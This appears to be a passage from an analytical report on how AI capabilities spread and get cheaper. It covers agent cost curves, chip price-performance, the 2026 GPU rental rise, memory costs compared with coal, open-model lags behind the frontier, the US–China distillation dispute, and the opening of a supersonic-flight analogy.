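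METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agents started from a version that people had already cut to about 86 seconds. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but these vanished when METR tested them again. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

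At the human rate, a 1.5% gain costs about $3,750, so an agent that spent $10,000 to get it would cost more than two and a half times as much. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the contest so far.

This result fits Ord's curves, in which an agent makes progress cheaply at first, then spends more and more for smaller gains. But it comes from only one problem, which people had already worked hard on. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that a more economical one would have found much larger gains. METR also used models older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and did not measure what a person could do working with an agent, which is how most researchers use one.

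### How long a high cost lasts

Ord and the reply both follow models that were the best available at their release. Jean-Stanislas Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, argued that this misses the later fall in cost, because newer models reach the same level with fewer tokens and at a lower price per unit of computation. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, and can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Denain estimates that, together, fewer tokens and lower prices cut the cost very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

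Ord also argued that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer answers, so customers must pay for the gains every time they use the model. He compared two curves that OpenAI published for a mathematics test. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second curve is half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Denain accepted that longer answers account for much of the gain, but thought the 10,000 figure unreliable because OpenAI's curves had few points and no numbers on the axes, and because one training method had gained more than twice as fast as another in a separate study.

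Denain's rate can be combined with Ord's hourly costs to find how long a buyer would have to wait. If an agent costs c per hour of human work at release and the cost falls d-fold each year, it reaches a target c* after

wait = ln(c / c*) / ln(d)

The table sets a target of $12 an hour, a tenth of the human wage Ord uses, and leaves his figures unadjusted even though they are probably too high.

| Hourly cost at release | Cost falls 2× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
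|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (o3 at its sweet spot) | 1.7 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| $120 (GPT-5 on two-hour tasks) | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| $350 (o3 at its full time horizon) | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Ord and the reply disagree about whether each new frontier model costs more per human hour than the last. If the cost stays the same, the formula gives a constant wait. If it doubles with each year's models and then falls 5-fold a year, the wait gets about five months longer with each year's models. The reply's data favour a constant wait, at least for software tasks that a computer can check.

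Denain doubts that his rate will hold indefinitely. Below some size, a model may be too small to be a capable agent, however it is trained. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on the benchmarks that supply the price data. A buyer with messier work may therefore have to wait longer for a cheaper model than the table suggests, or keep paying for the larger one.

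## Whether computing hardware will keep getting cheaper

Better hardware explains only a modest part of the yearly fall in AI prices. But it lowers the cost of both training and inference, and most developers can buy it, whereas a rival's new algorithm may stay secret. A dollar spent on new chips bought far more computation in 2025 than in 2023, but the rent for a chip released in 2022 rose by more than a third in 2026.

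### What a dollar of chips buys

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the average performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by about a third each year.

The calculation for each quarter Q is

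performance per dollar (Q) = Σ TPP_i × units_i(Q) / Σ price_i × units_i(Q)

where units_i is the number of chips of type i that buyers bought in the quarter and price_i is what they paid for one. TPP, total processing performance, is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Without that multiplication, a chip that does many rough calculations would look better than one that does fewer precise ones. The sums run over 24 types of chip, and the ones that take the most money count the most.

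The measure rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went on one Nvidia chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which took nearly 80% of spending by the end of 2025. The H100's performance per dollar rose only about 25% over the whole period, or 8% a year, partly because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and partly because of inflation. Nearly all the gain therefore came from new designs, though Epoch AI gave most other chips a single price throughout, so it would have missed later discounts on them. The prices of closed AI models follow a similar pattern, falling mainly when a new model replaces an old one.

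The 49% rate is shaky to extrapolate because three years cover only one change of chip generation, but a longer comparison supports it. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold improvement per dollar over nine years, or about 49% a year.

### What peak specifications leave out

Peak speed is the most a chip could do if it never had to wait for data. Epoch AI modelled how far real use falls short in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It took a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. While the rack reads customers' prompts, its speed of calculation sets the pace. While it writes answers, it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token, and the speed of the memory sets the pace. If the rack overlaps the two jobs, and each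 customer sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, serving B customers at once takes about

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The left-hand term is the time for calculation, and the right-hand term is the time for moving data. With 100 customers, memory is the limit, and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 customers, the two terms are equal, and the rack generates about 667,000. The cost per token therefore depends a lot on how many customers share the rack, and a specification sheet can't show this.

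Epoch AI then fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Long prompts reduce output much more than these shortfalls do. Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Agents often send prompts that long because each step includes the record of the work so far.

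The choice of measure can change which chip is the better buy. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 has 50% more peak performance than the slightly older GB200 and costs about 13% more. But a rack of either chip moves data from memory at the same speed. The newer chip therefore does slightly less work per dollar on jobs limited by memory speed, unless those jobs can use its larger memory.

Peak performance figures can also understate progress. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* that the best GB300 set-up in their firm's benchmark produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 set-up, at about 70% higher total cost of ownership. Each token therefore cost about a tenth as much, though peak performance per dollar was only 2.3 times higher. Many operators won't match these set-ups, and some of the gain comes from software. Three software techniques alone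 raised output 14-fold on one Blackwell chip.

A similar pattern appears across the whole stock of chips. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li measured the capacity to run agents with an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Each unit of raw computation could thus do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If so, the 1.4-fold yearly hardware gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed may be too low for inference, and some of the gains they credit to algorithms may come from chips.

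### The rents of 2026

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour from cloud providers, under contracts that last from a few days to five years. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks rents on one-year contracts for the H100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU). The rent fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also sells this data and arranges some of the deals, so it profits from a busy market.

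Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. Most people in the industry had expected the H100 to lose value as Blackwell chips arrived, because they produce tokens much more cheaply.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run many steps at once and use far more tokens than a chatbot does. Open-weight models and image and video generators also increased demand. Supply tightened because memory prices soared in January and AI server assemblers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud providers then postponed new data centres, and the large AI laboratories kept renewing their contracts for old chips, which left fewer available to other customers.

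Rents were still high in the autumn, but volatile. The trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These measures count different kinds of rental, so they can't simply extend SemiAnalysis' series, but all are well above $1.70.

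### Scarcity and cost

Suppose buying, housing and powering an H100 costs a cloud provider $1.20 an hour. When chips are plentiful, providers undercut one another until the rent is close to $1.20. It can fall further, because the provider has already paid for the chip and any rent above the running cost is better than leaving it idle. When chips are scarce, the rent rises until enough customers stop renting. A customer that earns $10 from an hour of computation will pay $3. The provider then makes $1.80 an hour above its costs, although the chip is no harder to make.

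Wright's law concerns the cost of making a unit, so high rental prices for chips during a shortage are not evidence against it. The cost of computing performance still appears to be falling. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a data centre costs $38.10 per watt to build with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, and $37.40 with the GB300, but that Rubin more than doubles performance per watt. They also note that Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had hardly raised their prices.

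A hardware shortage still matters for diffusion because customers pay the rental price of hardware, not its manufacturing cost. The shortage may last some time. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token demand, by rough indicators, grows about 10-fold. It expected those willing to pay for frontier capabilities to face higher prices, and ordinary users to move to smaller models.

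Henderson's semiconductor data included products whose prices held steady for years and then fell steeply, and AI chips could do the same once supply catches up. But if rents stayed high for many years while producers kept expanding, scarcity would be a less convincing explanation. Some input would probably be getting more expensive, or not getting cheaper, and memory is currently the most likely candidate.

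### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share for logic, the part that calculates, stayed at 13% to 14%, while the share for packaging, which joins the memory to the logic, fell from 19% to 15%. The memory shares are uncertain by several points, and the ranges for the two dates would overlap if all the cost estimates were wrong in the least favourable directions at once.

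Memory's rising share of component costs doesn't prove that memory got more expensive, because newer chips have more of it. A rack of GB300s holds about 50% more memory than a rack of GB200s. The steep price increases came afterwards. Nishball and colleagues estimate that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, and Epoch AI reports that demand for high-bandwidth memory exceeded supply, with AI chips using more than 90% of 2025 production. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending for the 2026 financial year to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

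However, components account for only about a quarter of what chip buyers pay. The four designers' components cost about $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's sales figures add up to roughly $196 billion of chip purchases that year. The two totals cover slightly different sets of chips, so the share is approximate. The rest of the price covers design, software, assembly and profit.

### How coal set a floor under the price of electricity

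An input that never gets cheaper can eventually stop a product from getting cheaper too. The most careful study of this is by McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, who reconstructed what it cost to generate electricity from coal in the United States between 1882 and 2006. They split the cost of a kilowatt-hour into operation and maintenance, fuel, and capital:

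TC = OM + (COAL + TRANS) / (ρη) + SC × CRF / (CF × 8760)

COAL is the price of a ton of coal, and TRANS is the price of carrying it to the plant. ρ is the energy in a given weight of coal, and η is the plant's efficiency, the share of that energy it turns into electricity. SC is the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity. CRF converts that cost into a yearly loan payment and depends on the interest rate. CF, the capacity factor, is the plant's actual output as a share of what it could produce at full capacity for all 8,760 hours in the year.

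They then worked out how much each variable contributed to the change in total cost, in cents per kilowatt-hour at 2006 prices.

| Variable | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant efficiency | -15.04 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | -7.03 | -0.08 |
| Construction cost | -3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | -2.94 | +0.17 |
| Coal transport | -0.71 | -0.29 |
| Coal price at the mine | +0.65 | -0.09 |
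| Energy content of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| Interest rate | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Total | -27.24 | +1.76 |

The cost fell by 90% up to 1970 and then rose by 57%. Construction costs fell until about 1970, doubled by 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls, and then levelled off.

The price of coal had no long-run trend. McNerney and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the price, p, to

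p_t = γ p_(t-1) + μ + ε_t

where ε is random noise. If γ is 1 and μ is 0, the price is a random walk, meaning that each year's price is last year's plus an unpredictable change. They estimated γ at 0.956, give or take 0.053, and μ at a value indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that this is how traded raw materials behave. If anyone could easily foresee a rise in the price, traders would buy coal now and the price would go up at once. A technology is different, because its cost depends mainly on accumulated knowledge of how to make it.

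Coal prices fluctuated even though they had no overall trend, and between 1968 and 1978 they alone raised the cost of generating electricity by 64%. McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if plants started getting cheaper to build again, fuel would make up a growing share of the total cost, which would settle on a "fluctuating floor" that moves with the price of coal.

The decades when coal did not set a floor on the cost of electricity are the most useful part of this history for AI. Early plants turned less than 3% of coal's energy into electricity, and the average later passed 30%. The fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour fell for decades, even though coal got no cheaper, because plants used less coal to generate it. Coal became the floor only in the 1960s, when average efficiency in the United States stopped rising at 32% to 34%. An input sets a floor when its price doesn't fall and producers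 can no longer find ways to use less of it.

### Which AI inputs could play the part of coal

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the building cost is spread evenly over five years without interest, operating costs are about a tenth of the total, and electricity is only part of them. If capital costs per unit of computation fell at the rate implied by 49% yearly gains, and operating costs per unit never fell, the two would be equal after a little over five years. But operating costs per unit are also falling, because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. Electricity would set a floor on costs only after that improvement stopped, as it did for coal plants. Getting enough power to a site is a separate problem.

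Memory is more likely to limit how much cheaper hardware gets in the next few years. It made up about 16% of spending on chips in 2025, so if its cost per unit of work never fell, chips could get only about six times cheaper even if everything else became free. At 2026 memory prices, the limit would be tighter. Factories that make ordinary memory were running above 90% of capacity in the spring, and Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat high-bandwidth memory as the limit on how many AI chips companies can produce through 2027.

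Unlike coal, though, memory is a manufactured product whose makers can improve the design. McNerney and colleagues mention a similar case, the purified silicon in solar panels. A jump in its price made solar cells more expensive in 2005 and 2006, but most of its cost comes from processing, and they thought it might behave more like a technology than a commodity. Solar panels have since become much cheaper. Developers can also use less memory. Kimi K2.6, for example, stores a compressed version of the text it has already read, which takes roughly four times as much calculation for that step but moves much less data to and from memory. In the coal formula, this would count as a rise in η. The present shortage therefore looks more like the silicon shortage than a permanent floor on prices, though a 2025 forecast based on that view would have been badly wrong about 2026.

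Logic fabrication and packaging together made up about 28% of chips' component costs in 2025, or roughly 7% of what buyers paid. If TSMC doubled its charges for both and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost about 7% more. TSMC's factories may still limit how many chips are available, since Nishball and colleagues expected demand for its most advanced production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026.

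The designer's margin is the biggest part of a chip's price, and it depends on market power. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Google pays close to manufacturing cost for its own chips while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling these chips to outside customers. If that competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, computing would get cheaper despite expensive memory, but the drop would happen only once.

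## How quickly other developers catch up with the leaders

Developers outside the leading companies have usually matched the best AI models within about four to seven months, often with a tenth of the computing power. Cheaper chips can't explain this, because the leaders buy them too. The measured lag varies by several months depending on the test and the definition of lag, and most published figures probably understate it.

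### The measured lags

Many of the figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For each test, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% and how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. It then finds the capability that best fits all of a model's results, so the index can rank models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

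In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match the record scores of closed models. Since January 2023, they had trailed by 3.5 months on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

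For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method. For each day, it found the most recent date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the frontier. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as a match if it scored above the frontier in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six when the open model's central estimate had to be above the frontier's.

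The 5% rule is generous because it can count a model as level even when it is probably worse. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Six or seven months therefore seems a fairer summary of the lag than four.

Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every record-holder was American. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The Chinese lag is longer than the open-model lag, probably in part because the Chinese comparison leaves out Meta's Llama models. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule here, counting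 two models as level only if their scores were within one point.

Anyone with a good gaming computer can run models that are somewhat further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card's memory, about 30 gigabytes, limits the size of the model. About 2 gigabytes go to overheads, and the data the model stores while working with an 8,000-token text takes another 6.6. The remaining 21 or so can hold about 40 billion parameters if they are compressed to 0.54 bytes each, as Epoch AI assumed. With 20,000-token texts, which are common for reasoning models, the stored data takes 15 gigabytes and the limit drops to about 24 billion parameters. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters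 and would need about 50 such cards just to hold them at the same compression.

Lags matter more in cybersecurity than in most areas because defenders can use them to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its first comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

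AISI warned that these results do not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities by October at six to seven months. Even so, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

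### Why the real gap is probably larger

All of these are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. It is more useful for someone asking when a new capability will spread, but it is a forecast.

If the leader is G points ahead and has been gaining v_L points a year, and the follower gains v_F, then

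backward-looking gap = G / v_L and forward-looking gap = G / v_F

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind the leader, and the leader gains 14 points a year while the follower gains 10. The leader was at the follower's current level 6.9 months ago, but the follower will need 9.6 months to reach the leader's current level. The difference is larger after a sudden jump. If the leader gained all 8 points in one release last month, it was at the follower's level only a month ago, while the follower still needs nearly ten months to catch up to the leader's current level.

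scaling01 calculated both gaps for Kimi K3. Its score fell between those of two OpenAI models that had come out 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, however, suggested that they would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. Anthropic's own staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February, so counting from that date would add another six weeks.

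The choice of tests changes the answer as much as the definition does. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 appeared to be only about a month and a half behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

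Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more heavily to public ones. The consumer-card study shows a similar pattern. Small models trailed the frontier by about seven months on two exam-style tests, but by 12 months when people compared answers and voted for the better one.

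The leaders also hold some models back for months. In *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the research institute Ai2, estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If a leader holds a model back for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a four-month gap between the releases means that the leader had the capability seven months before the follower. Lambert thinks this difference in timing is probably the main reason Chinese developers seem to stay at the frontier. The difference matters less to customers, who can't use unreleased models.

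### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Even a lag of seven months is surprisingly short for developers with so little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Part of the explanation is the access effect. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Followers' budgets also grow. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as it had used for V3 sixteen months earlier, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Suppose the leader trains with R times the follower's compute, and the follower has shortcuts that together cut the compute it needs by a factor d. The follower then matches the leader's model after

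wait = ln(R/d) / ln(6 × 2.2) years

With R at 10 and no shortcuts, the wait is about 11 months. A wait of four to seven months implies that d is between about 2 and 4. The inputs are rough, but they suggest that a severalfold advantage for followers, rather than a tenfold one, is enough to explain the lags we see.

Anson Ho's April 2026 Epoch AI essay examined how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could gain an advantage. One possibility is that they invent better methods. DeepSeek has produced well-known ones, including a way for a model to store less information about the text it has already read. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to look for savings, and a risky idea takes less compute to try in a small training run. But testing ideas still takes a lot of compute, and most of the leaders' compute goes on experiments. Junior researchers also earn more at the leaders, around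 $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google, which developed the transformer, and OpenAI, which developed reasoning models, both had plenty of compute. Ho concluded that the leaders probably invent faster.

Copying the leaders' methods helps other developers catch up, and sometimes they need only know that something works. An academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with few published details. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, several developers had their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

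Ho doubted that copying could make up for a tenfold difference. Ideas also flow from followers to leaders, especially when followers publish their models. A follower that knew every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, though followers would hardly need to experiment if copying were enough.

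### Distillation and what it saves

The clearest advantage for followers is distillation, or training on the outputs of a better model, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Strictly, distillation means training a small model on all the probabilities a larger one assigns to each possible next token. The looser and more common practice is to train only on the text the larger model writes, which any paying customer can collect.

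DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The scores below are percentages on a school mathematics contest (AIME), a set of competition problems (MATH) and GPQA's science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
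| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. The smallest model scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Ho estimates that the saving in training compute from distillation was several-fold on GPQA. The MATH results alone would suggest a saving of a hundredfold or more.

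Ho therefore looked for cases where the distilled model kept its abilities across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but Ai2 used other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the ones it distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. These examples measure different things, and Ho offered only a weak guess that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap in compute several times over but probably not close it. That agrees with the value of 2 to 4 for d, although d also covers every other advantage that followers have.

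The data for distillation are cheap. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic alleged that MiniMax collected 10 million exchanges with Claude, which may have come to 100 billion tokens if each exchange had about 10,000. Even at Anthropic's current price for its top model, $40 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $4 million.

Distillation doesn't replace training by trial and error. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expected distillation to matter less as developers relied more on that kind of training. Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more practice tasks and more compute for training on them. Lambert added in August that American data companies were selling practice tasks to Chinese developers, possibly the same tasks the American leaders use. Z.ai also concentrates on fewer uses than OpenAI and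 Anthropic, which have to serve customers with many different needs. Z.ai's flagship models can't process images, for example.

### The dispute after the September 2026 advisory

American officials began accusing Chinese developers of distillation soon after R1 came out. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made its own accusation in April.

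In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote in a joint advisory on distillation that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind proxy services and resellers, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said it had made development much faster and training cheaper.

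China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson said the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

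Independent observers mostly put distillation somewhere between these positions. Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has said Chinese models progressed rapidly partly because of theft through distillation. Lambert, a long-standing advocate of open models, thinks it isn't the major factor, and wondered why American companies had asked the government for help before fixing a known weakness that lets customers extract a model's reasoning. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could tuning models to the index or followers being able to see which direction works.

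The measured lags are not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Even without distillation, shared progress and growing budgets would let a follower match a leader's capabilities in about 11 months. Distillation can explain at most the four to seven months between that figure and the measured lag, and copied methods, tuning to tests and quick releases also explain part of that difference. But four to seven months is a large part of any lead in AI, so distillation can still be important even if it is ordinary practice, as the ministry says.

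### If leaders stopped selling access

If the leaders stopped selling access to their new models, followers could no longer distil them. The same formula gives a rough idea of the effect. The table also includes a leader with 30 times the follower's compute, because Ho thought the gap could widen as American companies build huge data centres and export controls limit China's supply of chips.

| Saving from shortcuts (d) | Leader has 10× the compute | Leader has 30× the compute |
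|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3 months | 8 months |
| 3× | 6 months | 11 months |
| none | 11 months | 16 months |

Losing a threefold saving would add a one-time delay of about five months to the wait in both columns. A wider gap in compute could add about another five months. Every entry would also lengthen if algorithms improved more slowly, or if leaders used their best models to speed up their own research, which the formula leaves out.

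Users would be affected much more at first. Today a company can rent a frontier model on the day of its release, but if the leaders stopped selling access, everyone else would have to wait for a follower to match it. The leaders would also lose the revenue that pays for their next models, so they are more likely to restrict access than to end it. Even partial restrictions have drawbacks, since companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, as Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plans would worry Chinese developers much.

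### If followers stopped publishing weights

Developers often change their minds about publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later planned a closed model and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba keeps its best models closed and publishes most of the others. Baidu became more open, publishing ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and promised to publish the weights after finishing safety evaluations.

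The case for withholding model weights is strongest in cybersecurity, because nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, disagrees. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that defenders benefit too. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that criminals can change their methods within a week, but a hospital cannot.

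If all followers stopped publishing, the models already published would remain available, and better hardware and software would keep making them cheaper to run. New capabilities would still reach paying customers, because followers could sell access as the leaders do. But buyers could no longer run recent models privately or adapt them freely, and fewer sellers would compete on price. Followers would also find it harder to learn from one another. Chinese developers build on each other's published work, which Lambert considers one of their main advantages.

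Closing one developer's models does little to limit the spread of their capabilities while another developer releases the weights of a model that is almost as good. To stop a capability from spreading, every developer able to match it would have to withhold its weights, and the number of such developers grows as training gets cheaper.

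## Supersonic passenger flight

Secrecy did little to keep the technology for supersonic airliners from spreading. By the end of 1970, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had flown airliners at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, and American companies had designs. Yet only two airlines ever ran a lasting supersonic service, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since 2003.

### Concorde, the Tu-144 and the Boeing 2707

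Britain and France signed a treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde. They expected the programme to cost £70 million, or about £1.8 billion in 2025 money. The British Treasury foresaw no financial return. A committee that reviewed the project largely agreed, but still thought it worth considering because other countries were pursuing supersonic flight and Britain might lose the market. At Britain's request, the treaty imposed heavy penalties for cancellation. By 1976 the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, or £12 billion to £16.7 billion in 2025 money, seven to nine times the estimate.

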